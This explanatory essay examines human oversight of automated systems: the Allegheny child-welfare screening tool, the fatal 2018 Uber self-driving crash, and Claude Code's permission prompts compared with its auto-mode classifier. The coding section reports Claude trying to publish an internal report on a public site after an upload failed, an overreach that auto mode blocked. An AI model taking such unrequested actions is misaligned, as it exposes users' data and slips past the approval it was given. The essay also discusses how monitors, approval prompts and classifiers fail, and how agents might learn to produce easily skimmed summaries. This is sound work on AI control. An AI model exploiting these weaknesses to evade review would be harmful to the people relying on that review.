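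An agency can look for faults of this kind by pooling its staff's overrides, meaning every decision that goes against the score. For each report, it would log the displayed score, the inputs behind it and the decision, then look for what the overrides have in common.

Suppose staff investigate 30% of reports correctly scored between 11 and 15, but 60% of reports scored in that band that should have scored higher. If half the scores in the band are too low, the overall rate rises to 45%. A screener who handles 20 such reports would investigate nine instead of six, which could easily be chance. Across 400 reports, the agency would see 180 investigations instead of the expected 120, and chance alone would typically move that number by only about nine. Allegheny's staff could choose whether to investigate more than 600 scored reports a month, so the county could probably have collected 400 in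 this band within a few months.

The real data contained a similar signal. Staff investigated around 30% of the reports with the lowest displayed scores, but only a very small fraction of those whose correct scores were lowest. An analyst who wondered why staff so often rejected the tool's lowest scores could have compared a few dozen files with the tool's inputs and would very likely have noticed the false zeros.

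Early in a deployment, it is hard to know how often staff should be expected to disagree with the tool. A fault present from the first day causes no sudden change in the rate of disagreement that would reveal it. The county could have built a baseline by scoring reports from before the launch and checking how often staff had investigated at each score, as the researchers later did. Routinely comparing the tool's inputs with the underlying records would have found this fault faster, without using overrides. Pooling overrides is more valuable for faults that nobody has thought to test for.

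It also matters which disagreements an agency records. The second version of the tool, which the county introduced in late 2018, proposes an investigation by default for the highest-risk reports, and supervisors must give written reasons for deciding against one. These reasons are useful to pool, although having to write them may discourage some overrides. But this rule only captures cases where staff think a score is too high, and most of the faulty scores were too low. Investigating a report with a score of 13 does not formally count as an override, even if the screener thinks the score should be higher.

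### Race, and the tool in 2026

Staff discretion also reduced the racial disparity that the tool's scores alone would have produced. Fogliato and colleagues calculate that if the tool had chosen which reports to investigate, with the overall rate unchanged, it would have picked 66% of those involving Black children and 51% of the rest. Staff who used the tool investigated 62% of reports involving Black children and 53% of the rest, the same nine-point gap as before the launch.

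Another Carnegie Mellon study found that the tool would have marked 32.5% of Black children for a "mandatory" investigation, compared with 20.8% of white children, according to Associated Press' *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022). The study also found that staff disagreed with the scores about a third of the time and reduced the disparity. County officials called the research "hypothetical" because the tool never decides alone. Kath Xu, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, asked whether a tool that had cost over a million dollars was worth having if staff kept disagreeing with it and disparities stayed about the same. Disagreement alone is a weak objection because a useful second opinion will sometimes be wrong, so the better test is whether staff make better decisions with the tool than without it.

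The fault makes the early years a poor basis for that test. Cheng and Chouldechova found that white children's scores were more likely to be too high. At the same displayed score, staff investigated reports about Black children more often, but this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the fault. Someone who studied the displayed scores without knowing about the fault could have blamed staff for the difference.

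More recently, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) found that the tool had reduced racial disparities in both investigations and removals from home. Two of the paper's three authors helped develop the tool. An earlier unpublished analysis by the tool's developers found no statistically significant effect on the disparity in investigations.

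Allegheny County still uses the tool. Its Department of Human Services reported more than 80 screening decisions a day and listed similar tools in Los Angeles County and three Colorado counties (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). As of October 2026, the department's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* states that staff use the score alongside their own experience and expertise. The department describes the score there as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years, although the designers trained the second version to predict court-ordered removal from the home.

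## Safety drivers in self-driving car tests

A safety driver sits in a self-driving test car and takes over when it goes wrong. The driver may have two or three seconds to react, after hours in which the car needed no help. Child welfare screeners in Allegheny County, by comparison, had about half an hour with each report before they saw a score. On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car. The safety driver had been streaming a television show on her phone.

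The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transportation accidents, used the car's data and video to reconstruct the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo SUV to which Uber had added its own automated driving system. It was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. The road was dry and lit by streetlights, and the car was traveling at about 44 mph.

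| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; system classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classification changes to "bicycle"; predicted path is outside the car's lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classification returns to "other"; system plans to steer around her | Looking down |
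| 1.2 | System recognizes an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Alert sounds; system starts to slow the car gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Operator's steering switches the system off | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors had detected Herzberg in time, but the software failed to predict her path. Whenever it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators told investigators that they routinely met people doing so.

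Uber's engineers built in the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When a situation called for very hard braking, the software waited while it rechecked the hazard or the operator took over. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software did not brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber relied on the operator to handle these emergencies, but the system did not alert her when the delay began.

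About 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded a warning that it was switching off, and the operator took control three seconds later, even though a show was already streaming. On the final approach, she had only a fifth of a second of warning before impact.

The Volvo's factory-installed safety system might have helped, but Uber had it switch off whenever the car drove itself. Its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The car would have missed her in 17 of the variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

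The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash. For the lower figure, the NTSB assumed that the operator first noticed Herzberg when the car came out of a curve, 243 feet away and 3.9 seconds before impact, and subtracted the 2.1 seconds that the car would have needed to stop. This understates the time available, because a car covers less ground each second while braking. At the braking force that police measured on that road, the car could stop from 44 mph in about 70 feet. By that calculation, the operator could have waited about 2.7 seconds before braking hard and still have stopped in time.

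### From two operators to one

Until the fall of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road. The other used a laptop in the passenger seat to follow the car's planned path and note anything unusual. Uber then installed a tablet that made the notes quicker to enter, and gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

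Entering a note on the tablet took only one or two taps, but the operator now had to look away from the road. Note-taking also gave operators a legitimate reason to look down, which made it harder to tell when one was distracted. The operator in Tempe told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data contradicted her account.

A second operator could also have seen the driver's phone. The NTSB describes the second operator as another chance to spot a hazard and a reminder to the driver of her responsibilities. Uber stopped using second operators without introducing an effective substitute.

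Each Uber test car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the video, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its rule on phone use. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Uber therefore knew before the crash that some operators used their phones, but it had no good estimate of how many.

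Regular video checks would have taken little time. Uber's Tempe center employed 254 operators and 16 supervisors. Watching one random five-minute clip per operator each week would have taken about 21 hours in total, or 80 minutes per supervisor. If an operator's phone use was visible in one of every five clips, ten weeks of checks would have had about a 90% chance of exposing it. The operator in the Tempe crash spent 34% of her time looking down while the car was moving, including 23 glances in the last three minutes before the crash, so almost any clip from that trip would have given a reviewer reason for concern.

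### Why watching a reliable machine is hard

Vigilance declines quickly. In the best-known experiment, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move in steps around a blank dial for two hours and report its rare double jumps. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour, about 26% in the second, and slightly more after that (*The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, 1948).

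Having little to do in a car is tiring, even with a road to watch. *Predicting Driver Fatigue in Automated Driving with Explainability* (2021) studied 20 volunteers in a Ford driving simulator that did the driving for them. The researchers used monotony rather than sleep deprivation to tire the volunteers. Based on earlier studies, they expected signs of fatigue after as little as 15 minutes.

Vigilance decrement does not explain the Tempe crash well. The operator had been on public roads for only 39 minutes, and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. Her attention also hadn't lapsed while she was trying to watch the road, since the show she was streaming had started before the car left Uber's premises.

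Automation complacency fits this case better than automation bias. The NTSB uses the term for inadequate monitoring of an automated system, typically because the system rarely fails. Both problems grow as systems get better, but a complacent person stops looking at all instead of looking and deferring to the machine. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, covering more than 800 miles, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Each uneventful trip made it seem safer to look away, but was little evidence of how the software would handle a person crossing in the dark with a bicycle.

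Vigilance decrement and complacency require different measures. Short shifts and regular breaks limit vigilance decrement, but they would have done little for an operator who was already watching television after less than an hour at the wheel. Preventing complacency requires someone or something that reacts when the operator stops watching the road, such as a colleague or a camera with an alarm.

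### What the NTSB found and what Uber changed

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. Contributing causes included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to a poor safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

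Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department or formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, without experience in safety management. Its only guidance on fatigue was a memo reminding supervisors to let tired operators go home. The company had a drug-testing policy but never tested the operator, even after the crash.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed nine months later, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It put two people in each car again, and the one behind the wheel no longer had to take notes. A new camera system sounded a chime when that person looked away from the road for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and required a break after two. The old limit was ten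 hours of driving, with a break after at most four and a half.

Uber also changed its software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the classification changed, accounted for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and braked in emergencies without the one-second delay. It left Volvo's own safety system on as well. When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with software from September 2018, the simulated car started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

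The most valuable effect of these changes may have been to make the operator less important. The NTSB was more guarded about the staffing changes, concluding that the second operator and the real-time monitoring "begin" to address the failures of oversight. A system that sounds a chime when operators look away from the road can't detect when they are looking at the road but thinking about something else.

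### Was the operator to blame?

The operator bore most of the legal consequences. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, but charged her with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of probation.

Many people find it unfair that the safety driver was blamed. Uber gave her a task that humans are "very poor" at, according to the NTSB's summary of the research. It also removed the colleague who might have kept her alert, added note-taking to her work, switched off the Volvo's emergency braking and seldom checked the video of its drivers. On this view, some driver was bound to fail sooner or later under these conditions, and she was blamed because she happened to be in the seat.

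The case against the safety driver is that she had a clear duty and broke it. Uber had trained her for three weeks to watch the road, with her hands near the wheel and a foot above the brake. The training covered pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks. She knew that operators were not allowed to use phones, and Uber could fire them for doing so. Boredom is a poor excuse for streaming a show for the whole trip, even if it might excuse a wandering mind. She also told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse, but the evidence contradicted this.

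The reply seems right about her. She had working controls, a clear view of the road and the knowledge to recognize a pedestrian, and nothing suggests that she was unable to put the phone away. She therefore met the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for moral responsibility. The NTSB describes one of her glances, lasting 26.5 seconds, as deliberate distraction, and her prolonged distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency". The second description is rather lenient, since she was watching television at work, though 73 uneventful laps probably made it feel harmless.

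But her guilt doesn't make Uber's plan reasonable. An employer with hundreds of operators must expect some to break the rules. If only one in twenty would watch a phone when nobody was checking, Uber's Tempe center would have had about a dozen such people, and Uber had already caught 18 across its operations. Dismissing each one after an incident would not have protected the next pedestrian. The operator's duty is a good reason to hold her responsible, but Uber also had a duty to find out whether its operators were watching the road.

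### Taking the safety driver out

By 2026, the main question at the leading companies was when to remove safety drivers altogether. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, removes them city by city. In Charlotte, North Carolina, it started with specialists behind the wheel and planned to carry only employees in driverless cars before admitting the public (WSOC-TV, *Specialists behind the wheel as Waymo tests driverless tech in Charlotte*, 2026). In July 2026, it announced that it would remove safety drivers in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver (Holt, *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities*, 2026). It began carrying public riders in San Diego on September 1 (KGTV, *Waymo welcomes first San Diego riders starting Tuesday*, 2026).

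Tesla opened its ride service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in each car as a safety monitor, usually in the front passenger seat. Monitors in that seat could watch the road but couldn't reach the brake pedal, so they had less power to act than Uber's operator did. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announced the end of in-car monitors in Austin in early 2026. Signs that the whole fleet had stopped using them appeared only about seven months later, according to *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The evidence came from a website that tracks the cars, and both that article and Bonk's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026) describe the change only as possible.

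Both companies have staff who help the cars remotely, but their job differs from a safety driver's. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo said that its remote agents do not continuously monitor the cars. When a car meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle, it sends a request. An agent gives advice, usually within seconds, which the car's software can reject, and then returns to a pool to wait for the next request. About 70 agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo (2026). The company said these agents had never driven its cars remotely on public roads. Some can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, but Waymo had used this only in training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

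Tesla gives its remote operators more control. It told Markey in a March 2026 letter that they can take over a car as a last resort, starting from a standstill and driving no faster than 10 mph. They too respond to requests from the car or a rider.

Remote assistants who answer a car's requests for help avoid the worst of the vigilance problem, because they don't have to stare at a road where nothing happens. But this only works if the car recognizes that it needs help. In Tempe, the software did not recognize an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, so a remote assistant could not have saved Herzberg. Waymo acknowledges that it did not design its remote assistance to avoid collisions in real time. Once a company removes the safety driver, nobody can correct a dangerous mistake that the car hasn't noticed.

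The rules for remote staff vary widely. Tesla told Markey that its operators typically do 7.5 hours of active work per shift. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, assigns its remote specialists to 12-hour shifts (Aurora, 2026).

| Job | Staffing | Limits on working time | Checks on attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber operator, March 2018 | One per car | 10 hours of driving; break after at most 4.5 | Video, rarely reviewed |
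| Uber operator, from December 2018 | Two per car | 4 hours at the wheel; break after 2 | Chime and report to supervisor |
| Tesla remote operator, 2026 | Pool that answers requests | About 7.5 hours of active work; at most 5 days in a row | Software that detects inattention; random audits of cases |
| Aurora remote specialist, 2026 | Pool that answers requests | 12-hour shifts, 3 or 4 days in a row | Limits on personal devices; recorded sessions |

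Longer shifts are easier to justify for people who answer requests than for people who watch a road, though a 12-hour night shift is tiring in any job. In its letter, Tesla did not answer Senator Markey's questions about how often remote staff step in, how long they take to respond, and whether they have contributed to any crashes, so it is hard to judge whether the staffing is adequate. Markey's office (2026) found a "patchwork of safety practices" across the seven companies it questioned. It argues that a car with nobody behind the wheel needs much stricter safeguards for remote assistance than one with a human backup.

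### Evidence for removal

A test record with a safety driver on board measures the car and the driver together, so a good one does not show that the car is safe alone. If the driver brakes for a pedestrian whom the software has misjudged, the log records another mile without a crash. To find out what the car would have done, engineers have to replay each takeover in simulation without the driver's intervention. They also have to test situations that have not come up on the road. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes such tests of how Waymo's software handled possible collisions, including rare ones, before the company let its cars drive alone. Waymo used these tests along with several other methods to decide when the cars were ready.

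Waymo told Markey that over its first 127 million miles without safety drivers, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers in the same areas. This is strong evidence for the places where the cars drove those miles, but weaker evidence for a new city. By August 2026, Waymo's cars were in 15 US cities and still encountering situations they had no script for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). That is a reason to repeat the stages in each city, as Waymo does.

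There is much less public evidence about Tesla's cars. According to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026), Tesla announced in September 2026 that its cars had driven more than a million miles without an in-car monitor, up from 380,000 in late July. The mileage doesn't show how often the cars crashed, and a million miles is too few to learn much about deaths. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, and about 40,000 people die on the roads, or roughly one for every 80 million miles. Even a car with 50 times that death rate would have a better than even chance of driving a million miles without killing anyone. Data on more frequent events, such as minor collisions and near misses, would be more informative at this stage. A company could also decide in advance how low the rates of these events must be before it removes the monitor, much as Utah set a condition for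 ending full review of AI prescription renewals.

If safety results later worsen, a company can put safety drivers back into ordinary cars. Tesla will not be able to do this with the dozens of Cybercabs it sent onto Austin's streets in September 2026, because they have no steering wheel or brake pedal, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Tesla Launches Steering Wheel-Free Cybercabs in Austin* (2026).

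## Permission prompts in an AI coding agent

A programming agent, unlike a moving car, can wait for its reviewer. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, originally paused before each command until the developer approved or rejected it. The developer could take as long as they liked, and a rejection blocked the command. But in a study Anthropic published in August 2026, people answering such prompts approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands.

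### How the prompts worked

A developer gives Claude Code a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug, and the agent works through it in steps. It reads and edits files, and it runs shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. A shell command can run a set of tests, but it can also delete a folder or send a file to a stranger's server. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the original default as deliberately conservative, because the agent asked for approval of every file write and every shell command. The company now calls this setting manual mode. A command goes through these steps:

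1. The agent proposes a command.
2. The program pauses and shows the developer the text of the command.
3. The developer approves it, approves it and tells the program not to ask again about such commands, or rejects it.
4. If the developer approves, the command runs, and the agent uses the result to choose its next step.

Permission prompts guard against harm that a review of the finished code would miss. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. They surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. This difference could easily be due to chance.

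### Why users stopped reading them

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and a high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Many of the rejections were probably unrelated to danger. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they intervene, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% said it was about to run a risky command.

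Users' settings are better evidence. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off either all permission prompts or those for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. About half of those who used Claude Code in a terminal had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt, and nearly all of these people had written very broad rules. About 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive because a Python program can do nearly anything a shell command can. New users use full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, and the share rises with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

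Switching off the prompts is understandable. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one developer said that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. Of the 107 practitioners who answered the survey's questions about prompts, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skim them, and 21% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher.

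Reading the prompts carefully doesn't always help either. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products consist of a raw command on a single line, which gives the user very little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. In one case, the prompt gave only the file name of the script to be run, so approving it allowed whatever the script contained. That user was in much the same position as Cigna's doctors, who saw that two codes didn't match but did not see the patient's file.

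### The study with 1,053 testers

To measure how many dangerous commands people catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

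The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, its automated check, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and that people rejected only six that the check allowed. By subtraction, both the testers and the check stopped 137 commands, and neither stopped 110.

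| | Person rejected | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the automated check caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than the check alone. The testers did worse than usual on the 116 commands that the check missed. They caught six, but at their overall rate of 13.6% they would have caught about 16. Presumably some commands were hard for both to detect.

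As a rough estimate, if 100 of every million commands are dangerous and the study's rates hold in real use, the automated check alone would let 11 through. Having a person also answer a prompt for each of the million commands, at five seconds each, would take almost 1,400 hours and stop about 0.5 more dangerous commands on average.

The share of dangerous commands that testers stopped also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate stayed the same. This decline in scrutiny as requests repeat is known as approval fatigue. It resembles vigilance decrement, in which people watching for rare events become less attentive, but here the person has to respond to every prompt, and responding soon becomes a habit. Some of the drop may also reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since those who clicked quickly would get through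 more.

Fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. Even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Breaks and shorter sessions might bring a tired reviewer back to catching about 17% of them, which is still far too low to rely on.

### How far to trust the numbers

The sample is large enough that the margin of error on the testers' catch rate is about two percentage points, so chance is not a serious worry. The artificial setting is a bigger concern. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But people who know they are being evaluated are often more careful than usual, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while real ones can be subtle. It is hard to say whether the setting raised or lowered the catch rate overall.

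Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the study cannot distinguish between two explanations. Every tester might catch about one dangerous command in seven, or one tester in seven might catch nearly all of them. In the second case, an organization could give the job to its careful reviewers, but it would have to test each person repeatedly with planted errors to find them.

The 89% would also mean less if the automated check raised many false alarms. Anthropic had run an earlier version of the check on 10,000 real commands and other actions from its employees' work, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. Although the version and the test were different, this result makes it unlikely that the 89% came from indiscriminate blocking. There is no comparable false-alarm rate for the testers.

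Anthropic sells Claude Code, which is more useful to customers if it can work for hours without interruption. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog entry with the same title as Anthropic's article, readily believes that auto mode works better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he notes that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the company's safety claims. That seems right, although the gap between auto mode's catch rate and the testers' is so wide that bias in the test probably doesn't explain all of it. If a neutral test halved auto mode's catch rate and tripled the testers', auto mode would still be slightly ahead, at about 45% to 41%.

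More importantly, the study compared the automated check with ordinary prompts, not the best possible ones. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 approved or denied every action based on plain descriptions that included details such as the recipient or the amount of money. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that overstepped the request and allowed 94.1% of those the task required.

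The two catch rates are not directly comparable. An assistant that buys a $25 airport lounge pass without being asked is a different problem from one that tries to erase a disk. Yan's participants also had only 18 prompts to answer, and more than a third were for something they had not requested, so they had good reason to stay alert. But the result suggests that 13.6% is not a fixed human limit. People do better with a few prompts they can understand than with a long series of raw commands.

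### Sessions from real use

Anthropic also studied harm in real use by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged manual-mode sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto-mode sessions.

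This comparison is weaker than the controlled study for two reasons. First, the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 100 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer. Manual mode would then have 6.3 seriously harmful sessions per 100,000 and auto mode would have 7.2, which would reverse the ranking. Nobody can rule this out without knowing the share of sessions flagged in each mode.

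Second, users chose their own mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. Developers who followed this advice would use manual mode more often near live systems, where serious harm is possible, and auto mode more often where little could go wrong. Manual mode could then look worse even if its prompts were working well. The figures are consistent with auto mode being safer, but they add little to the evidence from the testers.

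### Approving steps and approving plans

In plan mode, Claude Code studies the code and proposes a plan, and it cannot edit anything until the user approves. Users reject 39% of these plans, but only 3% of individual permission requests.

A developer is much better able to judge a plan than a command. A plan is in ordinary language, and the developer can check it against what they wanted. They review it once, before the work begins, so sending it back takes little time and can save hours. A command comes up mid-task and often makes sense only to someone who has followed the previous steps. Of the four conditions for an effective reviewer, both kinds of approval give the developer the power to say no, but a plan gives them far more of the knowledge they need to use it.

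The 39% figure shows that people engage with plans, but many rejections are probably requests for a better plan. The controlled study planted no dangerous plans, so it is unknown how often people catch them. Approving a plan also can't cover everything the agent does afterward. In one session at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt. No developer would have found that step in a plan, because Claude came up with it only after the upload failed, so a person or an automated system still has to check individual commands.

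### What replaced the prompts

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began to make auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its paid plans. Recent versions of Claude Code start in it in most terminal sessions. The software now handles the routine checks as follows:

1. Rules set by the user or their organization come first. They can forbid an action outright or require a person to approve it.
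2. Low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project, go ahead.
3. A second AI model, called the classifier, examines most other actions, including shell commands. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into an approval.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user.
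5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to manual approvals.

The classifier usually blocks an action instead of passing the question to the user. This matters because users may approve actions that an automated check has correctly flagged. In another of Yan's groups, an AI model screened the assistant's actions and referred the doubtful ones to the participants. The model referred all seven actions that nobody had asked for, but participants approved 46% of them.

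The fallback to manual approval has a similar weakness, but it may work better than the old prompts. A user who has seen no prompts for an hour is not tired of them, and a series of blocked actions is a clear sign that something needs attention.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) distinguishes three ways of overseeing an agent: steering, real-time monitoring and post-hoc auditing. Auto mode moves most of the real-time monitoring to software, leaving the user to steer through the plan at the start and audit the finished work at the end. Reviewing the finished code is a lot of work, and it does not replace checking the commands. If the classifier misses a command that copies a password to another server, a reviewer who reads only the code will probably miss it too. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers said they log or audit what their agents do.

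Other companies have made similar changes. Gomes and McPeak, who announced an automated reviewer for the coding tool Cursor, give the same reason as Anthropic, that people stop reading prompts carefully after seeing enough of them.

### The case for redesigning the human role

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, draw a different lesson from approval fatigue. They argue that long use of automated systems wears down the attention, understanding of the system's actions, and skill in the underlying work that good oversight depends on. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is for its rare failures. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer", and that the way companies build and deploy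 agents makes this worse.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on signals such as user approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favor agents that produce confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which would make problems even harder for users to notice.

On this view, a catch rate of 13.6% is a reason to redesign the reviewer's job rather than hand it to software. Mitchell and colleagues propose asking for the reviewer's own judgment before showing the agent's, grouping related actions to be reviewed together, planting known errors to detect lapses in attention, and rotating people between tasks. They also want reviewers to regularly do some of the work without AI, so that they keep the skill to judge it.

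Mitchell and colleagues argue that we can't count on people adapting to agents as they did to search engines. They say that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorize as they happen, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to be sure of catching up. They also argue that better explanations and logs won't solve the problem, because these help only people who still have the attention and skill to use them.

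Mitchell and colleagues' strongest argument is about loss of skill. Anthropic's study is not evidence against it, because a test of a single session can't show what happens to developers who let software check their agents' commands for years. But clicking "approve" fifty times a day is also unlikely to keep anyone in practice. The evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite comes largely from other kinds of automation and from users' own accounts, and they have not tested their remedies as a package on coding agents.

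Their proposals also overlap with what replaced the prompts. They recommend automated checks for whatever needs no human judgment, limits on what an agent may do without approval, and review of whole batches of work. Unlike a purely automated approach, their proposals also take into account how developers use the time they save. Developers may well oversee their agents better than before if they spend that time studying plans and finished work, but if they use it to run five more agents, fewer people will understand what any one agent is doing.

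### High-stakes changes

Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. The company says auto mode reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because the classifier it relies on makes mistakes. A mistake that a developer could undo in a minute on a laptop might destroy customers' data on a live system.

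The study in which people missed 86% of the dangerous commands neither supports nor undermines this advice, because its participants were answering a stream of mostly trivial prompts. A developer who is about to change a live database knows that the next command matters and has time to look up exactly what it will do. They may also know things that no classifier has access to, such as that a colleague is in the middle of moving the same data. Nobody in the study worked under these conditions, so a team that relies on such reviews would be wise to test them.

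Human review also has to be rare to be worth much. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains how to write a rule that always requires a person's approval for certain commands and leaves the rest to the classifier. For example, a team could require approval for every command that changes the live database, so that its developers see a prompt a few times a week instead of every ten seconds.

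## Physicians and analysts checking AI advice in randomized trials

Several research teams have run randomized trials to test how well physicians and data analysts review AI advice. These professionals are trained to judge the evidence behind advice, so they should be better reviewers than people clicking through a stream of commands. The teams gave them advice that was sometimes wrong, or that favored one option for no good reason. The professionals corrected some of the bad advice but let a good deal of it through, and few realized what the AI was doing.

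### A diagnostic aid that stopped working

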